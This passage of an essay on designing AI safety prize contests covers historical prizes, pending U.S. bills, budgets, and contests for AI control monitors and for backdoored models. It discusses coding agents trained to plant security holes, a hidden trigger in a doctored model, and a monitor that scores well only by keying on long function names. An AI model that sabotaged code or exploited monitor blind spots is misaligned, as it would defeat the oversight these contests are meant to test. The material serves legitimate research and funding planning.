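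Newcomers could also enter the field through mentoring programmes and camps. Cywiński and colleagues did their research on secret knowledge during MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In early 2019, someone commenting on the end of the AI Alignment Prize thought that AI safety camps, where beginners work on projects together, had been significantly more effective than the prize. Nobody has compared the two properly, and people who join a camp have usually already decided to work on AI safety. But a camp or mentoring programme gives beginners colleagues even if their first attempt is poor, while people whose ELK proposals won neither a prize nor an honourable mention, roughly 140 proposals in all, gained only practice.

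## How a safety prize could leave a research community behind

Six AI safety contests awarded a total of about $709,000 between 2017 and 2025, and the field would probably be much the same today without them. Older prizes, and a few recent ones in other fields, suggest what a sponsor could do differently. The four prizes at the top of the table seem most likely to have left a lasting community.

| Prize | Existing field | Clear test | Repeated rounds | Shared results | Follow-on funder | Outcome |
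|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude rewards, 1714–1828 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Navy and shipowners | Enlarged a field |
| DARPA road races, 2004–07 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Google | Revived a field |
| Netflix Prize, 2006–09 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Online shops and streaming companies | Enlarged a field |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE, 2007–18 | Barely | Yes | No | Unclear | NASA and investors | Helped to found a field |
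| DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2012–15 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Google, briefly | Lean years, then a boom with other causes |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Pentagon, for one firm | One firm and some returning teams |
| Ansari XPRIZE, 1996–2004 | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Virgin Galactic, for the winner | No clear community |
| Lunar Lander Challenge, 2006–09 | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | NASA | Two firms, since failed |
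| Kremer prizes, from 1959 | Barely | Yes | Yes | Unclear | None | Skills moved to other fields |
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | Small | No | Yes | Yes | Foundations and AI companies | Field grew for other reasons |
| ELK contest, 2022 | Small | No | No | Partly | Foundations and AI companies | Question survives, verdict provisional |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | A few customers | Too early |
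| ARC Prize, from 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Start-ups and AI companies, in part | Still running |

All four successful prizes had a follow-on funder, but this is partly true by definition, since a community only counts as lasting if someone other than the sponsor pays for it. The more telling difference is how many teams the new money reached. Virgin Galactic and the Pentagon each paid one firm, whereas Google hired from rival teams and NASA let nine companies bid for its lunar deliveries.

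Sharing results is the next most common feature, found in three of the four successful prizes. A clear test doesn't distinguish the successes, because the Ansari XPRIZE and the Cyber Grand Challenge also had one. Repeated rounds seem to help teams return, but they didn't keep the companies that won NASA's lander contest in business.

Thirteen prizes are too few to separate the effects of these features. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and the four successes also differ in subject, century and size of purse. The pattern suggests a design worth trying, but it is too weak to predict how that design would turn out. A sponsor can choose the test, the number of rounds and the rules on publication. It has much less control over whether a field already exists and who will pay later, though it could look for a follow-on funder before announcing the prize.

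### Which safety problems have a clear test

Without a clear test, a sponsor depends on judges, as most of the early safety prizes did, though a clear test may not create a community. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* sorts safety problems by how precisely a sponsor could describe a winning entry, and the table follows that order. Some of the designs in the last column are Delaney's suggestions, and others are based on how earlier contests went.

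| Problem | Possible test | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how data centres use their chips | Does a device meet a written specification at a set cost? | Fixed target or a promise to buy |
| AI control | How much sabotage by a strong model does a weaker monitor catch? | Yearly leaderboard |
| Interpretability | Does a method find something the organisers planted in a model? | Leaderboard with new models each year |
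| Alignment in general | Expert judgement | Small awards for partial results, and grants |
| AI policy | Expert judgement | Grants |

The first row includes a device that lets a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones. Engineers can specify what such a device must do and then try to defeat it. For AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad intentions, Delaney proposes a contest in which a monitor built on a weak model must flag a stronger model's malicious actions with a minimum reliability and within a cap on computing.

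Interpretability falls somewhere in the middle. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger that makes a doctored model misbehave, and an answer is either right or wrong. But Delaney warns that the field changes direction quickly, so a prize for one technique could be irrelevant within a year.

Delaney doubts that anyone can write a detailed enough specification for a prize on alignment itself. A sponsor could promise billions of dollars for a solution and pay only when a varied panel of researchers agreed that the problem was solved. Delaney thinks many smaller advances are more likely than one big one, which makes a single prize at the end a poor fit.

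The Fields Model Initiative's 2026 *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* shows how much of this a sponsor can build into the rules. It uses language models that teams had entered in the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for solving hard maths problems. For each problem, entrants receive either a model that passed all the organisers' robustness checks or one that relies on at least one misleading pattern, which the organisers confirmed by altering the problems. Each entrant's method must identify which kind of model it is, and its score is its accuracy on a hidden test set.

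A safety prize could copy nearly all of the structure of one mathematics contest. Anyone may enter, and people whose methods need a lot of computing can submit a short proposal to request time on a cluster of up to 128 advanced processors. There is a separate track for models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Entrants write technical reports and will meet at a workshop on 11 December 2026.

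### When a high score misses the aim

The organisers of the same contest found strong maths entries that relied on misleading patterns, so a good score did not always mean good reasoning. A safety prize could go wrong in the same way, with worse consequences.

Suppose a contest offers a prize for the best monitor for catching sabotage by AI coding agents. The hidden test has 1,000 pieces of code, and in 100 of them a model that the organisers trained to misbehave has left a security hole. Their training makes the model nearly always give the faulty function an oddly long name. An entrant trains a monitor on the practice examples, and it learns to look for long names, which can happen without the entrant cheating or even noticing. The monitor catches 98 of the 100 holes and wins. A model that sabotaged code without the organisers' training would not have this naming habit, so the winning monitor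 might catch almost nothing in real use.

The organisers could reduce this risk by having several groups create the sabotage in different ways and by keeping one kind out of the practice data. They could also pay a second set of contestants to write sabotage that defeats the leading monitors, and add whatever works to next year's test. A contest with only one final test can't be corrected this way. But new tests cost money every year, and a sponsor that spends its whole budget on the prize money can't pay for them.

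### Proposals for larger prizes

Rethink Priorities considered a far larger alignment prize, worth tens of millions of dollars or more, in a short study from early autumn 2022. Its researcher spent about 16 hours on it and had no previous experience with prizes, so the study's reasoning is more useful than its figures. The researcher was "mildly excited" about such a prize, but only if the sponsor ran it especially well.

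The main attraction of a big prize was that it might bring mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists to alignment, some of whom would stay. It could also raise the field's standing and push alignment researchers to develop stronger proposals for aligning AI built with existing methods. The main obstacle was that nobody had a suitable question. The study proposed three checks before launch: near-consensus among alignment researchers that the question matters, a favourable survey of the people the sponsor hopes to attract, and criticism from someone highly sceptical of such prizes. Organisers of earlier safety contests had found people more willing to enter when the topic was close to mainstream research, which suggests waiting until a well-cited paper has defined the problem.

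To estimate the benefit, the study compared the prize with the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million each for seven famous mathematical problems. By the study's guess, people had spent 7 million hours on these problems in about 20 years. If an alignment prize attracted one-fortieth as much work, it would add 175,000 hours, or about 5%, to the 3.1 million hours people had ever spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of work, and a $100 million prize that attracted the same number of hours would cost about $570.

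This comparison probably makes prizes look better than they are. Several of the mathematical problems were famous long before the Millennium Prizes, and many people would have worked on them without a prize. The study later questioned the comparison because the Millennium Prizes have unusual prestige among mathematicians. The comparison also counts hours spent during a contest, which are weak evidence of how many people would remain afterwards.

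A commenter on a forum copy of *AI safety prizes* thought that people overrate large purses and underrate finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it easy to take part. As an example, the commenter said that a blog's book-review contest had been better at finding talented writers than Open Philanthropy's expensive essay prizes. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with the evidence from farm machinery, where extra medals and prizes attracted more entries than larger sums did.

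The *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would have the National Science Foundation run prize contests that award each winner at least $1 million, or at least $10 million if the contest is on cancer. The foundation would have to publish a specific problem, measures of success and a way to check them, and it could run a contest in stages. Safety, robustness and interpretability share one of the bill's 16 categories, and the bill does not require a contest in that category.

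The bill's sponsors are more confident than the evidence warrants. Senator Cory Booker's office, in *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, describes prize competitions as "proven tools to spur innovation". The bill calls for a report on each winning entry within 60 days and a wider report every two years, but neither has to cover what happened to the other entrants. The bill also relies on money from other agencies, companies and charities, and its $1 million minimum could make it awkward to give many small awards for partial results. But the foundation already gives research grants, so it would be well placed to support promising losers through its usual programmes.

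An earlier version of the AI Grand Challenges Act failed in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI*. Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the new version on 9 February 2026. In June, AIP's page on the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* showed no further action in the Senate. The House science committee approved ten AI bills that month, according to Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026). But in September, PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, which tracks the House version, still listed it as in committee without a vote.

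Two of its House sponsors have also put AI prize competitions into a wider package, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which LegiScan lists as pending in committee. One of them, Jay Obernolte, included federal grand challenges in a discussion draft that June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

A smaller bill, the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, is much more relevant to safety. Two U.S. senators introduced it in December 2025. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to hold at least one prize contest for interpretability and one for adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to resist attempts to make it produce harmful or incorrect output. The bill would authorise $10 million over five fiscal years. The department could open different phases to different contestants, so one group could build robust models and another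 could try to break them.

This bill also calls for a report on how the results inform the two research fields, which is more relevant than a description of the winners. But the report is due within 180 days of the end of the first contest, when entrants may still be finishing work they began for it. A second report after five years would cost little and be much more informative.

### Two ways to spend $5 million

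Suppose a foundation has $5 million for the contest on catching sabotage by coding agents. It could promise nearly all the money to the best team after three years, or hold a round every year and keep most of the money for other purposes. The figures below are invented, but the grants are a realistic size. In its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for one- to three-year projects on detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models.

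| | One final purse | Three yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $4.5 million | $1.2 million, or $400,000 a year |
| Grants for promising losers | None | $2.4 million, or eight grants of $300,000 |
| Building the test and running the contest | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Maintaining the test for five more years | None | $500,000 |

Both plans assume that organisers can score software cheaply on rented processors. If running costs were nearly four times the prize, as they were in DARPA's 2005 road race, the foundation would have only about $1 million left for prizes.

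The single purse looks likely to attract more teams. If learning the problem takes $20,000 worth of work, the standard contest model predicts about 15 teams for the single purse of $4.5 million and only four for a yearly purse of $400,000. But the yearly plan would require each year's winners to publish their code. If this cut the cost of entry to $4,000, the model would predict ten teams for the same yearly purse. The ARC contests also suggest that the number of teams depends less on the purse than the model implies.

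After three years, the single purse would probably leave one rich team and about 14 that had worked without pay. The winner could fund a small group for 15 years at $300,000 a year, if it wanted to stay with the problem. The others would need new sponsors immediately, and they would have had little reason to share their methods. If the foundation had set a minimum standard and no team met it, the foundation would keep the $4.5 million for other uses. That is an advantage, though Rethink Priorities warned that an unpaid prize might harm the reputation of a field still getting established.

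The yearly rounds would leave behind three sets of published winning code, a test that others could keep using, and up to eight teams with grants. The foundation should award several of the grants after the final round, when losing teams are most likely to leave the field. If eight teams received grants and half later found other funding, four would still be at work, and newcomers could join them by running the same test. That would be a small community, but larger than most of the prizes in the table are known to have left.

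Whether the research community lasted would depend most on whether anybody else would pay in the fourth year. Schmidt Sciences or the British government's alignment programme might, but UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for 60 grants, so a losing team could not count on getting one. If no other funder appeared, the yearly rounds would mainly delay the teams' departure.

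The best prize format also depends on how progress happens. Better monitors probably come from many small improvements, which suits yearly rounds and shared code. A secure device for data centres might need one expensive effort that can't usefully be shared until it is finished, in which case a large purse or a promise to buy the device would make more sense. A single prize may also encourage more unusual ideas, as it did in the weekend software contest in Mexico.

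Delaney gives a financial reason to pay a prize late. A donor with very profitable investments can keep the money invested until somebody wins, and might more than double it. A reader of Delaney's post replied that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everybody could double their money in a year, an entrant would value £2 million next year no more than £1 million now. Most research teams can't invest like that, and they have to pay salaries every month. Delaney accepts that people without savings may be unable to compete for a distant prize, and suggests combining grants with prizes, as the yearly plan does.

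### Judges' time and diverted researchers

Alignment experts have little spare time, and the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize stopped running it partly because judging took so much time. Automatic scoring reduces the judging but shifts some of the work to before the contest starts. Rethink Priorities expected that someone with a strong understanding of AI safety would have to help choose and describe the problems. It also cited an outside estimate that at most five people were explicitly comparing the merits of different alignment research agendas. A sponsor needs such comparisons to decide which problem deserves the prize money.

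Delaney hopes that more capable AI will help to evaluate entries later. That is reasonable for checking whether code runs or a proof is correct. But entrants could learn to write essays that an AI judge rates highly, as they can with human judges, and could easily test many versions before submitting one. People would still have to examine the likely winners.

A more serious worry is that a prize may take people away from more valuable work. If most entrants already do alignment research, the sponsor has only moved them to a different question. Marie Buhl, a colleague of the study's author at Rethink Priorities, argued that the prize would not have much effect unless a large share of entrants came from outside the field, and that those most attracted by money might not be the best researchers. The study also pointed out that the sponsor could instead pay alignment researchers very large salaries,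 which would buy full-time work rather than a few spare hours.

A prize makes more sense than salaries when the sponsor doesn't know whom to hire and has a test reliable enough to identify good candidates. Before the contest begins, organisers can ask entrants what they would otherwise be doing, to find out whether the prize would divert them from other safety work. If nine out of ten name another safety project, the sponsor should probably spend the money on grants.

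### Gains in AI capability

Work on a safety problem can also make AI more powerful. A method that reveals why a model reasons badly may help a company train one that reasons better. The organisers of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge say they hope to speed up progress "in AI as a whole". That is a normal ambition for a maths contest, but a safety sponsor might see it as a drawback.

Rethink Priorities listed this problem and admitted it was not sure how to prevent it. One reply is that AI companies already spend so much on capability that a $5 million contest would make little difference. This is persuasive for most entries, but a single good idea can spread widely whatever it cost to develop. A sponsor can lower the risk by choosing tasks such as catching sabotage, where success mostly helps people supervise a model. It can also let organisers delay publishing a dangerous result, though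 this reduces sharing. Delaney considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive subjects in any case.

### Entries by AI agents

Entry counts were always a rough measure of a community, and AI agents make them less reliable, as the jump in ARC Prize papers in 2026 suggests. In a contest on coding monitors, one person could have agents build hundreds of versions overnight and submit the best under several team names. The leaderboard would list several teams, but only one person would have learned anything about the problem.

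A sponsor should welcome a good solution found by AI agents, but it shouldn't report the number of entries as evidence of a growing field. It could require a named person to explain each prizewinning entry to the judges, and instead count the people who attend the workshop, return the next year or use the test in later work. These counts are harder to inflate because each one requires people to spend time.

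Agents also change what the grants should pay for. A small team with plenty of computing may be able to do what once took a large one, so the field could produce more results while employing fewer people. The sponsor would then need to look for people who understand the monitors well enough to notice when a high score depends on a trivial feature such as long function names. Eight grants might be enough to keep some of them in the field, provided that the teams spend the money on people as well as computing.
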